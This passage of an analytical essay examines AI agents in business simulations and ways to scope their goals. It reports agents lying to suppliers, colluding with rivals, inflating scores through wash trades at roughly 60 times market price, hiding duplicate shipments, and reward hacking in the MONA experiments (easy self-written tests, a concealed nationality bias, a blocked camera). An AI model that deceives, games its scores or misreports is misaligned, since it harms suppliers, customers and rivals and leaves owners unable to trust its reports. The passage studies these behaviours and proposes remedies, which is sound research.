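None of the three models in the September games colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with about $2,400 more than either rival on average.

These agents also earned more than the ones in July. The Japanese technology site TechFeed gives average July balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, or roughly $17,600 in total. The September total was about $26,600. The models were different, so this doesn't show that cartels failed to raise profits. At least some of the improvement probably came from running the business better, because GPT-6 Sol also made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine with no rivals to collude with.

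By contrast, Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than its predecessors and also earned less. To measure how much collusion affects earnings, researchers would need to run the same models with and without the ability to make agreements. The September results do show that an agent can reach one of the highest scores so far without colluding.

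All three September models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had access to the true figure when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the figure up. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying another $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of a can by about a quarter. In a different run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

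A supplier's price affects the agent's balance as directly as a rival's does, and an agent that runs a machine alone has no rivals to influence. So it isn't surprising that agents that left their competitors alone still pressured suppliers. Customers could suffer too. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in total across the six July games, and that Opus 5.5 also refused to give refunds.

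### Swapping one firm's manager

A cartel shows that an agent tried to influence its rivals, but not how much any one agent's behaviour changed the others' profits. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by rerunning the same market with one manager replaced.

Eight firms sell three grades of product to three groups of customers for 500 simulated days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 worth of inventory. A different language model manages each firm, and once a week it can change prices, inventory, advertising, capacity, and spending on product development. Customers choose among the available products or buy nothing, so a better offer from one firm can take sales from the other seven. The agents can't see each other's accounts or send each other messages. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, less what it started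 with.

To measure one agent's effect, Yan and colleagues replaced it with a simple program that follows fixed operating rules. The other seven agents kept their firms and faced the same programmed economic conditions, but they could respond differently to their new competitor. For agent B's effect on firm A, the calculation is

effect of B on A = A's score with B in the market − A's score with the fixed program in B's place

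This is close to the definition of a footprint, which also compares a firm's score under two choices by someone else. Here each choice is a complete way of running a business for 500 days, and everyone else reacts to it. The next table gives average results from three sets of economic conditions, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Agent | Its own score, compared with the fixed program's | Change in its seven rivals' combined score | Change for all eight firms |
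|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$23,000 | +$134,000 | +$157,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +$14,000 | −$98,000 | −$84,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$53,000 | +$109,000 | +$56,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$327,000 | −$131,000 | −$458,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$460,000 | −$180,000 | −$640,000 |

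GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol improved their own firms' results by similar amounts but had opposite average effects on their rivals. A manager's own profit is therefore a poor predictor of what happens to the firms around it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did somewhat worse than the fixed program, yet its rivals lost more than any other agent's rivals.

The gain that rivals made with Astra in the market was mostly a smaller loss. All eight-agent markets lost money overall, and only Astra, Sol and Qwen had positive average scores across the whole study. Two-thirds of the 216 firms finished with less than they started with, and 16 went bankrupt. Astra's rivals lost some sales revenue but on average cut their spending by more, whereas Sol's rivals lost more revenue than they saved. Sol also took more customer orders than Astra did, which fits the idea that it put its rivals under more pressure. Yan and colleagues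 offer these explanations as hypotheses, since they didn't test what would have happened if the rivals had kept their spending unchanged.

The effects differed widely between rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about $196,000 when Sol was in the market, almost nine-tenths of the combined loss. The other six rivals lost about $26,000 between them. Qwen's presence had a positive combined effect, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by $346,000, so the other six firms must have lost about $213,000 in total.

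Most of these individual effects were unstable. Yan and colleagues looked at five comparisons for each of the 56 possible pairings of an agent with a rival it might affect. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied, in only four pairs. Even those four may be due to chance. If agents had no real effect on their rivals and the five results varied independently around zero in a bell-shaped pattern, about 9% of pairs, or roughly five of the 56, would still pass this test. That figure is only a rough guide, because three of the five comparisons used the same economic conditions and so weren't fully independent.

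The combined effects are somewhat better supported. With Astra in the market, the eight firms' total score was higher under all three sets of conditions, while with Sol it was lower under two of the three. In one set of conditions, Yan and colleagues also compared each agent with a firm that never changed its initial policy, and the market effect had the same direction for seven of the eight agents. But even if an agent had no real effect on the total, its results under the three sets of conditions would all point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

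One firm can affect another even if the direction of the effect changes from market to market. Sol might hurt Sonnet in a market where both compete for the same customers and help it in one where Sol's spending drives away a third firm. Sol would belong to the footprint of Sonnet's goal in both markets, although nobody could say in advance whether its presence would help or hurt Sonnet.

### A coffee supply chain and its closing date

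The firms in CEO Arena all sell the same kinds of product, while those in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) form a supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. All six firms are AI agents that can message and trade with each other. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 simulated days and has to earn as much net income as possible. Another model, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, runs the other five.

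Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the tested roaster, an average of $15,925 over three runs, and GPT-6 Astra came second with $14,369. The next-best model earned $5,577, and three of the eight models earned less than a simple rule-based program. Sonnet 5.5 did well partly because it offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked. They rejected many of these offers but lowered their asking prices, and it ended up paying about $4 a kilo while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues concluded that its lead was largely money transferred from the farms. The farmers had only two roasters to sell to, so each roaster had far more influence over them than it would in a market with hundreds of buyers.

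In these 90-day runs, no tested agent traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day tests in which both roasters had a target that no model had reached before. They told the agents that the board would replace any agent that missed the target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and several models took turns running the other.

When the target was $20,000 of revenue, Astra proposed or accepted an exchange in which each roaster would sell the other 30 kilos of coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price. Each firm could then record $30,000 of revenue from coffee worth about $500. In a second experiment, the target was $8,000 of net income. In one run, two Astra agents each sold the other one kilo of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 on its sale and kept the overpriced kilo it had bought in stock, where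 it didn't yet count as an expense.

The next table shows in how many runs, out of three, the two roasters made trades of this kind. The last column covers runs in which the simulation reduced the value of overpriced stock at the end.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target | Net-income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
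| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme needed a partner, so its success depended on who ran the other roaster. Sonnet 5.5 had the same revenue target as Astra but refused the trade because it had no real economic purpose.

The net-income scheme also depended on when the run ended. Unroasted coffee keeps for 60 days in this simulation, after which the firm has to write off whatever it hasn't used. In a 30-day run, the $12,000 kilo never expires. If the two agents had made the same trade on day 7 of a 90-day run, the coffee would have expired before the end and the write-off would have cancelled the profit, though they could still have gained from a trade in the last two months. Astra also asked for 90 days to pay, so neither firm would need the cash before the 30-day score was final.

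Revaluing the stock on the last day made such trades rare without changing the length of the run, but it didn't stop every attempt to inflate the score. In one variation, two Astra agents stopped selling their best coffee to retailers near the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

Retailers could lose sales because of an accounting trick between two other firms, even though they took no part in it. After the two Astra agents had exchanged their $12,000 kilos, one of them turned down both retailers' orders for roasted coffee. To fill the orders, it would have had to roast the expensive kilo first, which would have turned the kilo's price into an expense.

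The target may have caused the misconduct, since none appeared when agents only had to maximise net income. But the 30-day runs also differed in length, in the dates of festivals and bad weather, and in some of the models, and the counts come from only three runs each. Still, a single sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices, which suggests that the instructions mattered a good deal.

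### A small seller in a large market

Most of these markets have few firms, so each agent has more influence than usual. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts its agent in a more common position, running one shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. The simulated market is based on real listings from the trading site Alibaba.com. The agent starts with $80,000 and is scored on its net worth at the end, with leftover stock counted at a discount.

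Fifteen models had ten runs each, and their average results ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Just over half of the runs lost money. The best strategy that human experts had written in advance earned $436,195 using only information available to the agents.

None of the models had more than about 2.5% of the market on average. An agent of this size can do little to change its rivals' prices, but events in other markets still affected its profit. Pan and colleagues tested this with fixed strategies that differed in only one respect. A shop that took tariffs into account when choosing where to sell finished about $26,000 ahead of one that didn't actively choose its markets. A shop that checked the evidence before investing around events such as shifts in demand finished about $24,000 ahead of one that ignored them. Each difference is about 30% of the shop's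 starting money.

The shop is in the same position as the bakery in the furniture town. A good agent in Business Arena makes money by predicting tariffs, demand and competitors' prices and adjusting to them. The test therefore gives little information about how the same models would behave if they could change those conditions.

### Real shops

A few agents have run businesses with real goods and customers. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, in one of a series of trials that began with Anthropic's Project Vend. One agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which led to what Futurism called financial ruin. The agents failed because they made poor buying decisions, and competition played little part.

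Andon Labs has since tested agents called Luna and Mona in physical retail businesses. Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, but this figure doesn't include costs, so it doesn't measure profit. Mona also lost money on one event in return for publicity, which could pay off only in the longer run.

These shops have real suppliers and customers, so they are a useful check on the simulations. But they can't replace the simulations for measuring how much firms depend on each other, because nobody can rerun the same months for the same shop with a different manager running the shop next door.

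### New firms, horizons and simulated worlds

The main firms in these tests are there from the beginning. Andon Labs chooses the Arena contestants, while CEO Arena starts with eight firms and CoffeeBench with six. A firm can go bankrupt, but no new firm replaces it. Competitors in Business Arena change their prices, stock and advertising, but Pan and colleagues describe no new sellers. Opus 5 came closest to market entry when it started a wholesale business and planned to install a second vending machine.

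Because new competitors couldn't enter the market, the tests can't show how potential entrants affect a long-term goal. They may also overstate the value of influencing existing rivals. Outside the simulation, a cartel's high prices might soon attract a fourth vending machine, but agents in the Arena could expect to face the same competitors all year.

The tests also never vary only the scoring period. Vending-Bench always lasts a year and CEO Arena always lasts 500 days. CoffeeBench has 30-day and 90-day runs, but the timing of events also differs between them. The results therefore can't establish that a longer scoring period makes an agent more likely to influence others.

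CEO Arena could partly fill this gap. Yan and colleagues recorded each firm's cash every day, so they could compare an agent's effect on its rivals' cash after 30 days with its effect after 500. That would show how the effect builds up, but not how an agent would act if it knew that only the first 30 days counted. Large product-development projects in this market typically take 45 to 150 days, so an agent scored on day 30 would have no reason to pay for one. A proper test would put the same agents in the same market and change only the scoring date in their instructions.

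CEO Arena also leaves out labour markets, loans, regulation and competition for scarce supplies, so some of the slow responses described in earlier sections can't occur. An agent that expands can't push up wages as the furniture factory did, and no council can change the rules halfway through the run.

The penalties for misconduct are also unrealistically weak. Inc. Russia reports that the management in the July Arena games accepted complaints but never acted on them. With no risk of a fine, a simulated cartel can look better over a year than a real one would. The instructions also push agents towards a single financial measure. Vending-Bench agents know that only their bank balance counts, and CoffeeBench agents given a revenue target were told that profit, costs and the health of the balance sheet were irrelevant to the evaluation. These tests show what some agents do under such instructions,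 and the same model might behave differently if an owner also asked for honest dealing.

Agents may behave differently because they know the business isn't real. CoffeeBench's instructions describe the market as a simulation with no human user. Vending-Bench acknowledges that its models also knew they were in a simulation, and it treats its results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking how trustworthy the models are. A model might treat a cartel as a move in a game, like bluffing at cards. It might also behave better than usual if it suspects someone is checking its conduct.

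Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argued that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current AI models can reliably distinguish the two.

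## Setting the period and limits of an agent's business goal

An owner who worries that an AI agent might lobby the council or drive away a new competitor could score the agent on one month's profit instead of five years'. Most such efforts would then raise profit too late to count. But damage that appears after the month ends wouldn't count either, and some choices that look profitable in the first month do most of their damage later.

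### Extra advertisements at Google

Showing more ads on a search page can bring in more money immediately, but users who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning at Google and describe their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

Companies usually try out a change with an A/B test, which gives the change to one random group of users and compares them with another group. Running the test longer isn't enough to measure the effect of what users learn. If the change is to show more ads, for example, its direct effect is often much larger than the effect of learning, and the direct effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the site.

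The Google team solved this in two ways. After the test ended, they showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. To follow the learning during the test, they also showed the extra ads to a second group, whose users were replaced every day. Each day, the newcomers and the long-term group both saw the extra ads, but only the long-term group was used to them. If the newcomers click on 3.0% of ads and the long-term group on 2.7%, learning has reduced clicking by 10%.

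In ten tests that changed how many ads appeared or how Google ranked them, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which was higher when the ads were better and lower when they were worse. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for the business as well as for users, but they give no revenue figures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) suggests that other websites could also show fewer ads without losing money in the long run.

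For example, suppose a website earns $100,000 a week. Extra ads raise its revenue by 6% at once, but users gradually click less, until they click 10% less than before. If t is the number of weeks since the change, weekly revenue is

R(t) = $106,000 × [1 − 0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/10))]

| Time since the change | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +$10,000 |
| 13 weeks | +$17,300 |
| 20 weeks | About zero |
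| 52 weeks | −$134,000 |

An agent with a three-month target would show the extra ads, but one with a one-year target wouldn't. Removing the ads after three months doesn't undo the damage at once, because users still have their new habits. If users return to their old habits as quickly as they lost them, the site loses about another $73,000 in the meantime.

It may be unusual for a change to help in the short run and do harm in the long run, or the reverse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought such reversals were rare. Researchers at Microsoft found no test in which a clear result later became a clear result in the opposite direction.

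The exceptions included changes to the quality of content, games that push players too hard to spend money, and some pricing tests. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. The size of an effect can also keep changing. In a test on the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year.

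But A/B tests leave out much of what makes a five-year goal different. Suppose the firm that cut its price from $5 to $4.50 had first tried the lower price on a random tenth of its customers. It would have earned 5% more from them, and its rivals might never have noticed. Once every customer paid $4.50, the rivals would have matched the price and the firm's profit would have fallen to 17.5% below its original level. Similarly, Hohnhold and colleagues point out that their own method can't measure how advertisers react.

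### How the long run returns through a valuation

An owner who doesn't want the agent to sacrifice later years can add a proxy for those years to the monthly score. The proxy could be customer lifetime value (the profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship), goodwill (the part of a firm's value that comes from things like its reputation), or the share price. Each contains a forecast of later profit.

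Suppose a shop makes $10,000 in profit a month and a valuer estimates that the business is worth 30 times that. The agent's score for the month is $10,000 plus $300,000, so only about 3% of it comes from that month's profit.

The number 30 already includes an opinion about competitors. Suppose the valuer discounts later profit at a rate r a month. The valuer is sure of next month's profit, but thinks that in each month after that there is a probability λ that a strong competitor will end the profit for good. The value of the business, as a multiple of monthly profit, is then

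1/(r + λ)

With r at 1%, a multiple of 30 means λ is about 2.3%. If the agent persuades the valuer that λ is only 1.8%, the multiple rises to about 36. This raises the score by $60,000, or six months' profit, with no increase in sales.

The agent might consider two plans. The first is to cut prices, which raises profit to $10,500 this month but lowers it to $8,250 a month after rivals respond (the same percentages as in the earlier example). The second is to pay $4,000 for the right to rent the only other suitable shop in town, which keeps out a likely competitor and raises the multiple to 36.

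| How the owner scores the month | Effect of the price cut on the score | Effect of reserving the other shop |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | +$500 | −$4,000 |
| Profit plus 30 times this month's profit | +$15,500 | −$124,000 |
| Profit plus the estimate of a valuer who foresees the effects | −$52,000 | +$56,000 |

Valuing the business at a fixed multiple counts a passing gain as permanent, which makes the short-sighted price cut 31 times as attractive. A well-informed valuer avoids that problem but gives the agent a reason to keep the competitor out. The competitor might not open for two years, but its plans affect the valuer's estimate today, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive even with a one-month goal. A valuation that reflects later years more accurately therefore restores more of the long-run footprint.

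The valuer also becomes one of the actors the goal depends on. An agent that writes the monthly report could raise the valuation, and so its own score, by leaving out that a supermarket chain has asked about the empty shop. The owner gains nothing from the omission, because the chain will open anyway. A share price is harder to move with one report, because many traders contribute to it, but it responds to the same news about rivals and new competitors.

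### Predicting long-run results from short-run measures

Statistics can take the place of the valuer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction of a later result:

index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of early results and X is what the researchers knew beforehand, such as a customer's age. They use past records to estimate how Y depends on S and X, then apply that estimate to the early results of a new experiment. If each extra repeat customer in the first month has usually come with $200 more profit over five years, and a loyalty scheme brings in 50 of them, the index predicts a gain of $10,000.

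Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from early results there and records from three other sites. The estimate based on the first six quarters of employment was close to the actual effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the nine-year data.

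The method assumes surrogacy, which means that once the researchers know the early results and the background facts, also knowing whether someone received the treatment wouldn't improve their prediction of the long-run outcome. This assumption fails if the treatment also affects the long-run outcome in a way that the early results don't capture. Smaller school classes, for instance, might raise adult earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure. The method also requires the relation between early and late results to be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

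A price cut can violate both conditions. Suppose products with 10% higher first-week sales have usually earned a firm $5,000 more over the year, because good products sell well from the start. The firm then cuts a price and sales rise by 40%. The index predicts a gain of $20,000, but first-week sales contain no information about how rivals will respond, and once they match the cut, the firm loses about $114,000 over the year.

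Past records can also be misleading when no rival is involved. People with more free time may use a service more now and keep using it for longer, so a company relying on these records would overestimate what it would gain by getting everyone to use the service more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, in which a change raises use in the short run but drives customers away in the long run.

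The index can still be useful for decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company that wanted more revenue over 18 months did better when it used a surrogate index to choose whom to target. Choosing by revenue from the first one to six months gave no detectable improvement over its existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared an index with results after two months at Netflix. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also had a clearly positive result at two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes with such a result. However, two months is a short time for a competitor to open.

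Another problem is that the index may stop predicting the long-run outcome once an agent has to maximise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that use after 7 days predicts use after 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. Use on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts use on day 60. An agent would have a reason to search for tricks like this, and it could try far more of them than a marketing department could.

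### Rewarding a plan before its results

A person can also judge what an action will do later, before anyone sees the results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents this way. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at time t that leads to the highest total reward up to the final time T:

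r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The website from the earlier example could train its agent on this week's revenue plus its manager's view of the plan. If the manager expects users to tire of extra ads and marks the plan down by more than the $6,000 it brings in, the agent learns not to show them. If the manager has never heard of the problem, the agent learns to show them.

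Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by means that its designers wouldn't want, when the trick takes several steps. They compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings:

- An agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but easy tests, which its faulty programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.
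- An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe some nationalities' finances more negatively and used the tone to decide. With MONA, it didn't.
- An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole in front of a camera. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

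Unlike the business simulations in the previous section, the grid experiment separately varied how far ahead the agent learned to plan. Planning further ahead made cheating more likely, but also tended to improve performance up to a point. The cheating involved a camera in a toy world, so it is only indirect evidence about firms and their rivals.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the decision. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden use of nationality came back. A very accurate forecast causes the same problem, so *MONA Three Month Later* warns against letting the overseer consult a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Traders would recognize that a scheme was going to score well, even if the overseer would object to how it worked. Including a share price in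 a monthly score has the same weakness.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the grid experiment. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most agents had barely learned the task. These runs can't show whether a fully trained agent would exploit the learned overseer.

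MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as emailing rivals to propose a minimum price, which can pay off within days. To study cooperation between competitors, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but under both ordinary training and MONA they ended up bidding against each other as usual, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

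Even when the method works, an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The researchers therefore advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones. The method also depends on what the overseer wants. An owner who is willing to pay to keep a competitor out will approve a plan to do so, and the agent will learn to carry it out.

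### Limits on means

An owner can also restrict what the agent may do, regardless of its score. This works on agents the owner didn't train and doesn't require forecasting profit.

A ban on contact with rivals would rule out the emails that agents in Vending-Bench used to set up cartels. But it would also stop honest trade between competitors, such as buying each other's spare stock, and it wouldn't prevent tacit collusion, which needs no contact.

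A price band restricts this more directly. If a drink costs $1.50 and the agent may charge between $1.60 and $2.00, it cannot charge more than $2.00 even if it reaches an understanding with rivals. But the owner has to update the band when costs change, and a band that is too narrow leaves the agent little to decide. The owner could also let the agent change prices only once a week. This would make tacit collusion harder if every firm did it, because retaliation would be slower, but if only one firm did, prices might rise, as in Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow retailers.

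Spending caps work best against expensive schemes, but an agent can sometimes influence other actors for little money. In Dixit's model, leasing the two extra machines that kept a competitor away cost only £60 a month. A cap low enough to prevent that lease would also prevent many ordinary purchases.

Farquhar and colleagues object more generally that a list of forbidden actions is likely to miss some dangerous ones in business, where there are usually many ways to reach the same result. In a simpler setting, such as running the cooling in a data centre, engineers can list the dangerous actions and block them.

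An owner can write a limit into the agent's instructions or enforce it in software, for example with a payment system that blocks any transfer above $500. The software limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but a written one does. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a task in which 80% of attempts involved cheating. Asking the model not to cheat left the rate at 80%, asking it not to reward hack lowered it to 70%, and asking it to use only methods the designer had probably intended raised it to 95%. But in CoffeeBench, one added sentence stopped the inflated trades. A written instruction may therefore work well for one model and task and fail for another.

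### The law on pricing algorithms

Price-fixing agreements have long been illegal, and California has added rules specifically for pricing software. Its law AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It covers "common pricing algorithms", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as algorithms that have at least two users and use competitors' data to set prices or other commercial terms. This includes public data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

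The law prohibits firms from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Using one isn't illegal in itself. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes the ban on coercion as a new basis for liability. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may prohibit little that the Cartwright Act didn't already, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

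The change in court procedure may matter more. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains that a complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent action by each firm. This makes it easier to start a case when several firms' prices move together, though Morgan Lewis notes that federal courts may not apply the new standard. A companion law, SB 763, introduced civil penalties and raised the maximum criminal fines, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

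As Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith point out in *AB 325 and SB 763*, California's law applies to all industries, whereas New York's covers only residential rents. California's law could matter to shops that use agents from the same developer if those agents draw on data about rivals' prices. But it doesn't seem to cover two shops whose separate agents each learn independently that price cuts are unprofitable, because the shops share no algorithm and have no agreement. An owner who wants to prevent that outcome can't rely on this law.

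### Leaving the long-range decisions to people

The owner can reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to open another shop, sign a long contract or buy equipment, and let the agent set prices and order stock. The next table applies this and the other remedies to three harmful plans.

| Remedy | Showing too many ads | Paying to keep a competitor out | Agreeing on a minimum price with rivals |
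|---|---|---|---|
| One-month score with no valuation | Still pays | Stops paying if the competitor would open later | Still pays |
| Immediate reward plus a person's judgement (MONA) | Pays unless the person foresees the harm | Pays only if the person approves | Pays unless the person notices and objects |
| Price band, spending cap and ban on contact | Still possible | Possible only if it costs less than the cap | Possible only without contact, and within the band |
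| People decide on entry, contracts and investment | Still possible | A person has to choose it | Possible unless the owner treats it as a contract |

Judging an agent's business goal over a short period is more effective against slow schemes than against quick ones. The short period needs to be combined with limits on the agent's contacts and prices, and someone has to watch for damage that the monthly score doesn't measure.

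Owners want long-run profit, so there is a case for giving the agent a long goal. An agent scored on one month has no reason to buy equipment that takes a year to pay for itself, or to treat customers well if badly treated customers won't leave until next year. If people have to correct these decisions, the agent saves them less work, and they may correct them badly. Human managers can also be short-sighted, and those with long horizons have their own reasons to keep competitors out.

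An owner can instead pursue long-run profit through a series of short goals. Each month the owner reviews the results, decides whether to invest and sets new limits, and the agent does its best within them. If Barak and Edelman are right that greater intelligence helps less with distant outcomes, leaving the long-range choices to people may sacrifice little. A manager who decides to reserve the empty shop also knows the reason and is accountable for the decision.

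This arrangement limits the agent to a monthly goal only if the agent treats each month as separate. If it cares whether the owner will use it again, it has a reason to influence that decision, perhaps by making this month's figures look better than they are. Selection could also make an agent that looks only one month ahead serve a longer goal. Suppose an owner tries ten agents in ten shops and after a year keeps the one with the highest profit. If that agent won by colluding with its rivals, the owner has selected for collusion, even though no agent had a one-year target.

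The owner also has to look at more than the score. In the extra-ads example, an owner who reviewed the site monthly would see revenue up by $16,500 after four weeks. If the owner removed the ads then, the site would still lose about $33,000 while users recovered, compared with $73,000 if the owner removed them after three months. But the revenue figures alone would give the owner no reason to remove the ads. Someone would have to run a test like Google's or ask users what they think of them.
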